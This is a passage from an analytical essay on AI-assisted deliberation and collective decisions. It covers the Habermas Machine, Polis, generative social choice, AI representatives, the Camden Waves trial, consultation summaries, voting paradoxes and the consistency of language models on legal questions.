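Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that a mediator nobody understands can undermine the legitimacy of its output. They propose building explicit principles of fairness into the system and monitoring whether it follows them. Anyone can check how the voting rule turns five rankings into a winner, but the predicted rankings are harder to check and may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The residents' own votes in step 5 offer some protection, but residents can vote only on the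 statements that the simulated election selected.

### Whether it is deliberation at all

A more basic criticism is that people who never address one another are not deliberating. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments only wrote opinions and critiques and rated the system's statements, all in private. They could not ask an opponent for reasons, defend their own or answer an objection. In his view, the system takes preferences as inputs and searches for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to prefer.

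He adds that the system cannot end in disagreement, because it returns a winning statement even if five residents hold irreconcilable views about the flood charge. In the experiments, the researchers also controlled the agenda, since they had a language model generate the questions and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could choose its own questions, so his objection about the agenda applies to the experiments more than to the system.

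Tessler and colleagues reply to part of this in their original paper. They argue that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still differ. They also see advantages in privacy, because people who write alone face less social pressure and nobody can dominate the conversation. They acknowledge that participants lose body language and the chance to build relationships.

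The reply addresses the objection about disagreement better than the objection about privacy. Some exchange of reasons does take place, since a statement can convey one resident's reasons to another and a critique can convey a response. The participants who endorsed the final statement most strongly also moved most towards the others' original views. But the experiments do not show whether the reasons persuaded them or they were only reacting to what the rest of the group seemed to think.

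The Habermas Machine removes participants' chance to check whether others have understood them, which matters to people in a minority. In direct discussion, a resident who thinks a neighbour has misunderstood her can say so and see whether he now understands. With the Habermas Machine, she can criticise the group statement, but she cannot find out how the system used her words or whether anyone else saw her argument. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that several critiques make a similar demand that participants be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. A mediator could meet part of this demand by linking each sentence of its statement to the opinions behind it.

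The objection applies much less to the self-reflection trial, where participants used the AI only before they began arguing directly with one another. It is also weaker if a council uses a mediator for only one stage, such as drafting a text that councillors then debate in public.

### What Habermas required of agreement

Tessler and colleagues chose the name “Habermas Machine” because, they wrote, Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. But according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently serving as publicity.

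Palomo Hernández explains the difference using a 2022 article by Habermas. For Habermas, participants must be open to agreement, but a discussion need not produce it. People willing to be persuaded by a better argument engage in what he called communicative action, while those who only want to get their way are acting strategically, even if they are polite. Participants must also be free, equal and uncoerced.

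Habermas described actual consensus as unattainable. A decision that follows a proper discussion is only presumed to be reasonable. It may still be wrong, so people must be able to reopen it and to challenge any topic, including the rules of the discussion. Two residents meet his standard if they test each other's arguments about the flood charge, even if they still disagree, but not if they sign the same statement without considering any reasons.

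By this standard, the fall in division that Tessler and colleagues measured is neither necessary nor sufficient for good deliberation. The Discourse Quality Index comes closer to measuring what Habermas cared about, because it scores how people argue rather than the positions they reach. Whether groups should aim for consensus is a separate dispute.

### Telling better agreement from easier agreement

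Developers train AI mediators on what people have endorsed before, so the mediators make agreement easier almost by design. Researchers would need evidence other than endorsement ratings to show that the agreement is also better.

Vagueness is the easiest problem to test for. Everyone in the town could endorse a vague statement such as "the costs should be shared fairly". Researchers could then ask each person who endorsed it to choose between a flat charge, a charge by property value and a charge on the flood plain alone. If their choices differ as much as they did before the discussion, they have agreed only on the wording.

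Better agreement should also survive new arguments. Researchers could return after a month, present the strongest objections and any relevant facts the group had missed, and ask whether people still accept the statement. Some would rightly change their minds. But if support collapses much more often after AI mediation than after discussion with a skilled human facilitator, the AI has probably helped people avoid the hard part of the question.

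The outcome should not depend heavily on which mediator the group uses. Researchers could give the same opinions to several models and several trained people, then compare the winning statements. Some variation is harmless, because there are many good ways to word a compromise. But if one model reliably moves groups towards a flat charge and another towards a charge based on property value, the groups' agreement partly reflects the choice of model.

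Sætra notes that Tessler and colleagues did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. Li and colleagues partly addressed this gap by asking people how well they understood the other side. Just before the discussion, those who had used the chatbot gave higher ratings than the video group, but afterwards the difference was no longer clear. Self-ratings are also weak evidence of understanding. A more convincing test would be to have each resident write out an opponent's case and let the opponent judge its accuracy.

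Where there is no ground truth, it may help to judge an AI's influence against an outside standard. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose comparing it with opinion changes in Deliberative Polls. In their test, DeliberationBench, 4,088 people in the United States discussed 65 policy proposals with six language models, which substantially influenced their opinions. Each participant talked to a model alone, but the same comparison could work for groups. If a mediator moves people in roughly the same direction as a well-run human deliberation does, it is less likely to be steering them. The comparison assumes that such deliberations change opinions for good reasons, and a critic who doubts this will want to see the arguments that changed people's minds.

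## AI in decisions that involve thousands of people

A mediator that works with five residents at a time cannot include a whole town. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the difficulty as a trilemma. A democratic process should let as many people as possible take part, give each of them an equal voice, and have them think the issue through, but a process that achieves two of these tends to lose the third. Tessler and colleagues give an example of each case. A referendum is open to everyone and counts votes equally, but voters need not think about the question or hear the other side. Anyone can argue in an online forum, but organised interests can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll gives a small sample of citizens equal voices and time to think, but leaves everyone else out.

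Careful consultation can also be very slow. Tessler and colleagues recall that when the United States consulted patients, doctors and the public about a new rule for allocating donated kidneys, the result won wide praise but took 20 years.

Part of the trilemma arises because no official can read ten thousand opinions and weigh each one equally. AI could reduce this work in several ways. Opinion mapping breaks people's views into votes that software can count. In generative social choice, a language model reads longer answers and writes a short list of statements that represents them. AI representatives take part on behalf of people who are absent. The first two methods help the organisers, but they don't make citizens think harder about the question.

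### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is an open-source platform on which people vote on short statements. A convener, such as a council, writes the first statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own, of up to 140 characters, but cannot reply to anyone else's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides them into groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data on 271 conversations, the largest of which drew 33,547 supporters of the German political movement Aufstehen.

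Polis then looks for statements with strong support in every group. *Community by Design* (2025) explains that it ranks them by multiplying the levels of support across groups. Suppose Polis identifies two groups, 800 voters who live on the hill and 200 who live on the flood plain. The statement "only the flood plain should pay" is supported by 85% of the hill group and 5% of the flood-plain group. For "the council should compensate the owners of demolished houses", the figures are 65% and 60%. The first statement has more support overall, 69% to 64%, but Polis ranks the second far higher because 0.65 × 0.60 is 0.39 and 0.85 × 0.05 is only about 0.04.

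*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used Polis data to test whether statements win support on both sides just by being vague, which is also a concern in small-group mediation. It found that highly ambiguous statements did not bridge the two sides. Concrete proposals may bridge them more often.

A more serious weakness is that the ranking depends on how the software draws the groups. *Community by Design* calls the formula largely ad hoc, although it captures a crucial goal. Suppose that on the flood plain, where 60% support compensation, all 120 owners agree with the statement and all 80 tenants disagree. If Polis treats owners and tenants as separate groups, the statement's score falls from 0.39 to zero without anyone changing their vote.

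The number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis sorts participants into between two and five groups, so it reports at least two even when the public isn't divided. It also starts each calculation from the result of the last one, so the final map depends on how the conversation unfolded. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Neither number is necessarily right, but when a council reports that its residents fall into two camps, that number may be a result of the software's settings.

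Most participants also see only some of the statements. Where conveners let the list of statements grow, the median participant voted on 15% of them, compared with 93% where the list stayed short. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a common remedy, inferring the missing votes from those people cast. A statement's support may then rest partly on predicted votes.

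When Polis chooses which statements to show, it favours those that have already won agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected. A bug removed this advantage between March 2025 and July 2026. Conveners also influence the result by removing statements. In the conversations with growing lists, they rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, and Polis does not tell participants what happened to theirs.

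Polis achieves mass participation and, in a limited sense, equality, but sacrifices deliberation. Tessler and colleagues point out that votes on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views. For example, two residents may reject the same flood charge because one thinks it is too high and the other thinks it is too low.

### A short list that represents people in proportion

Designers can also start with fairness and derive the procedure from it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) aim to represent *n* people with a list of *k* statements. People rate from 0 to 6 how well a statement captures their view. The procedure assigns each person to one statement, with *n*/*k* people per statement, rounded up or down.

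The list passes the fairness test unless a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level and all rate the statements they were assigned below that level. A list that passes has what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation.

With ten residents and two statements, each statement represents five people. Suppose five residents want a charge based on property value and five want only people in the flood plain to pay. Everyone rates their own side's statement 6 and the other side's 0. A list with one statement from each side passes the test. A list with two versions of the property-value statement fails, because the other five residents all rate their assigned statement 0 and would all rate a flood-plain statement 6.

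The procedure builds the list by searching for a statement and five people whose lowest rating of that statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those five people aside and repeats the search with the rest. In this example, it picks one side's statement and then the other's.

If one resident changes sides, six want the property-value charge and four want people on the flood plain to pay. The test doesn't protect a group as small as four, so a list with two property-value statements now passes, even though neither statement reflects the views of the other 40% of residents. The procedure may still treat those four better than the test requires. After setting aside five of the six, it must choose one statement for the sixth resident and the four who disagree with him or her. If all five would rate a compromise 4, the procedure chooses it over a statement that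 any of them rates 0. A longer list protects smaller groups. With five statements, the test protects groups of two.

The mathematics works for any fixed set of statements, and a language model extends it to statements that nobody has written yet. The model writes candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them. It has to read a person's answers to predict their ratings, but it can write a statement without reading everyone's answers. Fish and colleagues prove that if the complexity of opinions is limited, a random sample of people is very likely to be enough for writing the statements, and the sample size need not grow with the population.

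The original proof assumes that the model writes and predicts perfectly, but in a test on people's views about abortion, its predictions were wrong by 0.93 of a point on average. In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the list by total word count. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, a list that gives both equal space could mislead readers, so their version gives the majority nine-tenths of the words.

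Fish and colleagues piloted the method in August 2024. They collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion, produced five statements and showed them to 100 other residents. Of these, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked the same language model, GPT-4o, to write five statements from the same answers, the figure was 78, so the more elaborate procedure gained little on this measure. The researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating, which inflated both figures. The pilot measured whether people felt represented, and no decision followed from it.

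A related rule has allocated public money, though on a small scale and without a language model. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a committee of randomly selected residents in Winterthur, Switzerland, that awarded 381,500 francs to 35 cultural projects. The rule gives each voter an equal share of the budget, which can go only to projects that the voter supports. The committee used the rule to allocate half of the money and decided the rest by discussion.

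### Representatives for absent citizens

Polis and generative social choice still require people to take part themselves. *Habermolt* describes a public platform where AI representatives take part for their users. Each representative first interviews its user and keeps written notes on their views. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user has chosen and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other representatives have proposed. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, combines these rankings to select a winning statement.

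The discussions have no fixed rounds, and the winning statement can change whenever a representative joins or a user edits something. Users can correct their representative's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email shows them one of their representative's recent actions that another model rates as especially likely to have misrepresented them.

The platform had hosted 140 discussions and 159 representatives when its developers reported on it in May 2026. Opinions that representatives wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Longer notes on a user did not make the opinions more distinctive.

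Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views. Still, the pattern suggests that a representative with little information about its user's view expresses the model's view instead. A thousand such representatives would look like mass participation but add far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

Of 91 people whose representatives had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. When users correct the notes, the correction affects future discussions but not the opinions their representative has already submitted elsewhere.

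The developers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The statements that best represented participants tended to be too general to act on, while the most specific ones matched participants' views poorly. AI judges scored the statements, so the results are weak evidence of what the users themselves would have said. Under a stricter standard, which *Habermolt* attributes to Jarrett and colleagues, representatives must reach the same collective outcome that the people they represent would have reached. To apply it, researchers would have to run the same decision twice, once with the people and once with their representatives. Even a perfect match would not show what citizens lose by delegating their part in the discussion.

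### What vTaiwan changed

The best-known public use of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that began in 2014. According to Shareable, it was created by g0v, a network of activist programmers that Taiwan's government had approached for help with the dispute over the ride-hailing company Uber. Yang and Bachmann report that vTaiwan has had over 200,000 participants and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation, but the number of laws does not show how much the consultation changed any of them.

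Polis is also only one stage of the process. *Conversation Networks* (2025) explains that discussions beforehand help produce good statements, and that interested parties meet afterwards to turn the statements with cross-group support into policy recommendations. It describes these conversations as being as vital as the software, so skilled human facilitators deserve part of the credit for any success.

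The Uber case also supports a more sceptical account. In December 2016, after the 2015 consultation, the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport to T$25 million (about $780,000). Previous fines had ranged from T$50,000 to T$150,000. Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reports that the new maximum was the highest in the world for such services. Uber announced that it would suspend its Taiwanese service in February 2017, saying the government had moved away from "embracing innovation". An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2019) attributes the law to an alliance between the government and the taxi industry, whose drivers' support politicians have good reason to seek.

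A public that wanted Uber regulated could have supported a heavy fine for unlicensed driving, so the law does not prove that the legislature ignored the consultation. But both accounts rest on what happened afterwards, and neither separates the consultation's influence from that of ministers, lobbyists and elections. A closer study would compare the statements that won broad support with the law's clauses, and identify any clauses that officials had not already planned.

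### The Waves trial in Camden

A more recent trial has a fuller public record. It tested Waves, a method that the think tank Demos and several partners developed to involve large numbers of residents in council policy. The London borough of Camden tried it first, on care for adults who are old, ill or disabled. In September 2025, the council promised to use "the power of AI" to let thousands of residents shape decisions (Camden Council, 2025). Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes what happened.

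| Phase | Residents | What they did | Digital tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Sept–Oct 2025) | Over 1,200 | Said what would matter most to them in care | Remesh |
| 2 (Nov–Dec 2025) | 41 | Heard experts, ranked themes, proposed actions | Zoom, PSi, KnowMore |
| 3 (Jan–Feb 2026) | Over 550 | Commented on the findings so far | Remesh |
| 4 (Feb–Mar 2026) | 30 | Agreed on what to expect from the council and others | Zoom |

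The project's phases pursued Fishkin's three goals through different groups of people. The 1,200 participants spent an average of 11 minutes each, while the panel of 41 had time to learn and argue. The panel came from a lottery among nearly 800 people who had volunteered during the first phase, so residents who had never heard of the project or had no interest in it could not be selected.

AI contributed much less than the announcement suggested. Remesh, an online survey platform, can predict how residents would vote on answers they have not seen, but the council did not use these predictions because of unresolved technical questions. PSi, which runs audio discussions without a facilitator in each group, was "not fit for our purpose". Among other problems, participants had to sort through 71 ideas in ten-minute discussions, too many to consider properly. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, an AI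 tool that answered questions using a set of trusted documents. By the last phase, the panel was using only Zoom.

Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that between 83% and 93% of the panel felt able to share their views in sessions where groups ran their own discussions. But one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word". As in the charity experiments, people's overall impressions don't always show who is not speaking.

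The panel's final expectations, such as fair pay for care workers and clearer information, won between 83% and 97% support. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) presented them to the council's cabinet in July 2026, asking councillors to note the findings and seeking no formal decision. The findings are to inform a care strategy due for approval in 2027. According to the paper, the council was already doing most of what residents had proposed, and took this as a sign that it needed to communicate better.

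The trial measured participation, satisfaction and whether residents felt heard. It reached many people who had never taken part in a council decision, which the paper attributes more to local outreach than to technology. The trial did not measure whether the council will make better decisions about care, and it had no comparison group that used an ordinary consultation.

### What a summary leaves out

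When thousands of people respond, officials mostly see a summary, so whoever or whatever writes it determines which views reach them. This problem is older than AI. In Camden, residents in the first phase gave 2,235 answers, which the council grouped into ten themes. The project team also condensed 142 proposed actions into 71. In Camden Council's impact report, also called *We Care* (2026), a gay resident describes hostile attitudes among care workers and a fear of being open with them. This account appears under "Choice and control", so an official who reads only the list of themes will miss it.

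AI reduces the work of producing such summaries, but it also makes it easier to stop reading the originals. The UK government built a tool called Consult to sort consultation responses. Its first live use was in 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult proposed themes for more than 2,000 responses, officials checked the themes, and the tool then assigned responses to them. Because this was the first live use, people also reviewed every response by hand. The government reported that the reviewers agreed with the tool most of the time and that the differences barely affected how the themes ranked.

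That result is useful if officials want to know which concerns are most common, but it does not show whether the tool preserves rare, important responses. Suppose 4,000 residents respond to the flood-barrier plan, and ten of them say the proposed route crosses an old rubbish tip. A ranking of themes would put the tip near the bottom, and a proportional list of ten statements would guarantee a place only to groups of 400 or more. Yet those ten responses might matter more to the decision than all the others. Frequency is a reasonable guide to what people want, but one well-informed resident can be enough to establish a fact. A council therefore needs both a fair account of opinion and a separate search for unusual factual claims to check.

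### Testing a summary

A fidelity test would show whether the summary matches what people said. Fish and colleagues tested their list on people whose answers the model had not seen, which is stricter than asking the original participants. A council could also add invented responses to a test copy of its consultation, including a rare one like the report of the rubbish tip, and count how many appear in the summary. It should repeat the test with responses in poor English or an unusual style, since a model might summarise those less accurately.

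Traceability means that an official can get from each theme to the responses behind it, and that residents can find out where their own response went. Polis falls short of this, because Gelauff could not reproduce the groups Polis reported from the data it publishes. Gelauff recommends that platforms record what participants saw and how the settings changed during the process. For a summary, the council would also need to record the model's version and instructions, so that others could rerun it and check whether the themes change. These records would also help expose deliberate slanting by whoever controls the model.

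A summary is contestable if people can challenge it and get it changed. Fish and colleagues propose letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's list, and adopting the list only if the votes on participants' statements reveal no group large enough to have been treated unfairly. This would catch an unfair list even if the model had made serious errors. A right to make corrections is not enough by itself, because few users in *Habermolt* exercised it. Camden took its findings back to the public, but asked what the panel should consider next rather than whether the summary was accurate.

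A faithful, traceable and contestable summary could still lead to a poor decision. Researchers could test how summaries affect decisions by giving some officials an AI summary of a past consultation, others a summary written by people, and a third group enough time to read all the responses. They could compare which problems each group noticed, what it decided and the reasons it gave. Outside experts could check the factual claims, and residents who had responded could judge whether the reasons answered their objections.

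## Whether AI makes collective decisions more coherent

A council with an accurate summary of its residents' views and a good estimate of the flood risk can still make decisions that contradict one another. AI might help keep a group's decisions consistent, because computers can compare far more statements than a committee can. Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, argues against involving generative AI directly in public decisions, but proposes that AI could help monitor the coherence of a society's expectations, actions and goals.

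A coherent decision can be inaccurate, as with the mayor whose consistent plan relied on a misread rainfall record. Coherence is also different from agreement. Two councillors who disagree about everything can each have a consistent view. A unanimous council can also contradict its own unanimous decision from last year.

Noise is unwanted variation in how different people judge like cases, as when two officials in a town value the same house at £150,000 and £200,000 for compensation. It makes the town's decisions incoherent if the town holds, as most public bodies do, that owners of equivalent houses should receive equal sums. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cited in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026), argues that algorithms can eradicate such variation. But removing noise isn't enough for coherence, because two rules can conflict even if officials apply each of them consistently.

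### Three councillors and a dam

Suppose an old dam stands upstream of the town, and three councillors vote on three statements about it.

| | The dam will fail | If it will fail, the town must rebuild it | The town must rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent. B expects the dam to fail but thinks the town could live without it, and C would rebuild a failing dam but thinks this one is sound. But majorities hold that the dam will fail, that the town must rebuild it if it does, and that the town need not rebuild it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and lawyers, who encountered it in courts with several judges, call it the doctrinal paradox. The council that approved a flood barrier but rejected both the tax and the loan had the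 same problem.

List and Pettit (2002) proved that when statements are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can always give a complete and consistent set of collective judgements while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for any combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, and settle each statement using only the votes on that statement, by the same standard for every statement.

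In the dam example, if two votes out of three are enough to carry a statement, the council contradicts itself as before. If two are not enough, the council must reject the first two statements and also "the town need not rebuild the dam", which has only two supporters. It then contradicts itself again, because it holds that the town must rebuild the dam but denies that the town must rebuild it if the dam will fail.

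A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) relaxes the first. Majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The three councillors cannot be lined up this way, because each is alone on one of the statements and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Discussion could help by leading people to see their disagreement as lying along one line, say from caution to thrift, even if none of them moved closer to the others.

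Rankings raise a similar problem. Suppose a third of a larger council ranks the options for the dam as rebuild, repair, remove; another third as repair, remove, rebuild; and the rest as remove, rebuild, repair. Two-thirds then prefer rebuilding to repair, two-thirds prefer repair to removal, and two-thirds prefer removal to rebuilding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this paradox to Condorcet.

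The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. With at least two people and three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can meet all four of the conditions that the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* lists:

- The method accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
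- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member's ranking always prevails.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which avoids cycles by giving up the third condition. Adding a new statement to the list can therefore change the order of two old ones. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings contain too little information for good social choices. An AI that interviewed every resident could collect more, such as how much each one stands to lose, but the town would still have to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's.

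Both theorems cover every method of combining views that could meet their conditions, so they apply to a language model that merges the councillors' opinions as much as to a show of hands. A model can always produce a consistent text, but only by violating at least one of the conditions, and it may not be obvious which.

### The argument from coherence

The case for using AI to make a group more coherent needs four premises:

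1. Unaided groups often decide incoherently.
2. AI can detect the incoherence and repair it.
3. AI systems' own judgements are coherent enough for this task.
4. More coherence makes a group's decisions better.

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from courts, where individual judges decide in the name of one institution. The direct test would be to give many judges the same case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that judges tend to take offence at this idea, and proposes instead training a separate model on each judge's past decisions and comparing the models' outputs.

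A few experimenters have nevertheless recruited real judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports that the change of defendant, though legally irrelevant, moved the share of judges who upheld the lower court by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. With so few judges, the true effect of the defendant could be about 30 points larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

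An influence that sways most judges the same way is strictly a bias, not noise, but it still makes a court's record incoherent because two defendants in the same legal position fare differently. In a second experiment, which comes closer to showing noise, judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. They reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, the law professor Eric Posner explained in a lecture summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

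These experiments show incoherence between people who decide separately, but they do not measure how often a council voting together contradicts itself. Council members also have colleagues, officials and old minutes to remind them of past decisions. Parent observes that a civil service at its best does this work, and that experiments in direct democracy have produced laws that critics call inaccurate, incoherent or both. The first premise is therefore well supported for officials handling similar cases one by one, and plausible but less well tested for a council's votes.

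### Finding a contradiction and repairing it

Detecting contradictions is the easier half of the second premise. Once someone has written the council's decisions as precise statements, a simple program can check whether they can all be true. Language models can extract those statements from years of minutes. This takes some judgement, because a council that resolved in March that the dam "must be safe" and in June that it would not pay for repairs may or may not have contradicted itself.

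Restoring consistency is much harder. The computer scientist Grossi compares two ways to do it in a worked example with the same pattern of votes as the dam. Under a premise-based rule, the council would keep its votes on the first two statements and accept what follows from them, so it would rebuild the dam. Under a conclusion-based rule, it would keep only its vote on rebuilding, so it would leave the dam alone.

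Under the second rule, the council must still choose what to drop. If it drops the statement that the dam will fail, it no longer has a reason to warn people downstream, but it keeps that reason if it drops the duty to rebuild instead. An AI can list all of these consistent positions in seconds, but the council needs a criterion other than consistency to choose between them.

If the council follows the premise-based rule, it can explain its decision to residents because a majority supports each step, but it spends the town's money on a dam that two of its three members voted not to rebuild. The conclusion-based rule respects that vote but leaves the council without a reason for it that a majority shares.

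Accuracy does not settle the choice either, even if every question is factual. Suppose the council must judge whether the school will flood, which will happen only if the dam fails and the water then reaches it. Three councillors judge independently, and each is right about each of these two questions 70% of the time.

| Chance that the council is right | Vote on each question, then infer | Vote directly on whether the school will flood |
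|---|---|---|
| If the dam will fail and the water will reach the school | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| If the dam will hold and the water would not reach the school anyway | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on the separate questions catches more real floods but causes more false alarms. Which rule is better therefore depends partly on a value judgment about how much worse it is to miss a flood than to close the school unnecessarily.

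The council keeps this choice if a tool reports the contradiction and lists the possible repairs. But a summariser that removes the contradiction from the minutes without flagging it determines whether the town rebuilds its dam, and the smoother the text, the less likely anyone is to notice. So the second premise is true of detecting contradictions, but an AI can complete the repair only if someone has already chosen which judgements to give up.

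### How consistent AI judgements are

Courts already use AI, although the third premise is unsettled. In a survey covered in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of the US federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool in their judicial work.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which repeated the war crimes experiment by giving the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had behaved similarly, while the federal judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like a judge, but this did not work. In the later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applied, AI models followed the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes,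 according to the University of Chicago Law School.

It is debatable whether this makes the model a better judge. A Washington Post column, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, remarks that the first result could show either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". The judges may have considered something that the legal rule leaves out. Posner doubts that rigid consistency is a virtue, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. But the relevant finding for the third premise is that the models treated like cases alike when a clear rule defined which cases were alike.

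Language models are less consistent when the law is contested. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which appeal judges had split. They had four language models write arguments for each side, then asked other models, in 20 different set-ups, to decide who should win. In a follow-up, swapping the order in which the two sides appeared changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for the large commercial models and in up to 58% for the small ones.

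Some of those switches would have happened without any swap, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time in one set-up. Two runs could therefore differ in as many as 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the 11% that switched may have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does seem to have reacted to the order. In one set-up it gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should differ in at most about 6% of cases, but the swap changed 18%.

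The layout of the conversation also affected the model's decisions. The model changed its earlier decision in 11% of trials when Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against that decision, and in 55% when they left the decision in view and then added the same argument. A councillor who objects to the model's first answer may therefore get a different result from one who puts the objection at the start.

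The advocate's skill also mattered. The more persuasive model typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Suttle and Lillis point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion, so this is not a defect in itself. But if two residents with equally strong claims for compensation get different sums because one used a better model to write the letter, the town is treating similar cases differently.

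Several other studies find similar instability:

- Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked older models identical hard legal questions more than once, with deliberate randomness switched off, and sometimes got opposite verdicts.
- *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models on Chinese judicial cases and found an average inconsistency of over 15% when details of the case changed, with characteristics of the judge among the influential ones.
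- *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about the ordinary meaning of legal language and found their answers inconsistent across different wordings of the question.
- Arbel and Hoffman asked models about disputes over 145 contracts, once whether the first party should win and once whether the second should. The two answers fitted together only about 85% of the time. In the rest, the model in effect found for both parties or for neither.

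People have these problems too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with human participants in simplified criminal cases, varying whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. The order affected GPT-4o strongly and the newer GPT-5.2 less, and earlier research had found that it also affects judges. Careful instructions did not reliably remove the effect.

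Newer and larger models have been more consistent, and those in use in late 2026 may be more consistent than any in these studies. But the models were most consistent where a clear rule already settled the answer, and less consistent on the contested questions where a group most needs help, which is a problem for the third premise. A council can guard against inconsistency with little effort by putting the same question to a model in both orders and several wordings. If the answer changes, councillors should treat the question as one the model has not settled.

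### Whether more coherence is better

If two factual judgements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so finding the contradiction is useful even if nobody yet knows which one it is. Contradictory plans can also be impossible to carry out, as when the council approved the barrier but would not fund it.

These are weaker reasons to maximise coherence. A council could become coherent by adopting all the opinions of one consistent member, but few people would call that an improvement. It could also remove an inconsistency by dropping a true belief. Parent describes a trade-off between acting coherently and adapting to diverse situations, and says, in what he admits is a caricature, that oligarchs sacrifice accuracy for coherence. The fourth premise also assumes that the town's values ought to form a consistent whole, which value pluralists deny.

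Replacing noisy judgments with consistent ones reduces error only if it does not add too much bias. If errors are squared before they are averaged, the average error of a set of valuations is the square of their bias (how far they are wrong on average) plus the square of their scatter (their standard deviation). Suppose officials value houses £10,000 too low on average, with a scatter of £20,000. In millions of squared pounds, their error is 100 + 400, or 500. A model that is always exactly £10,000 too low has an error of only 100, but one that is always £25,000 too low has an error of 625, which is worse than the officials' error.

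Groups that pool their judgements gain less from a model's consistency. If ten officials valued each house independently and the town paid the average, the scatter would contribute 40 instead of 400, for a total of 140. A perfectly consistent model would have to be within about £11,800 of the right price to do better. It is therefore much easier to justify replacing one erratic official with a model than replacing a panel.

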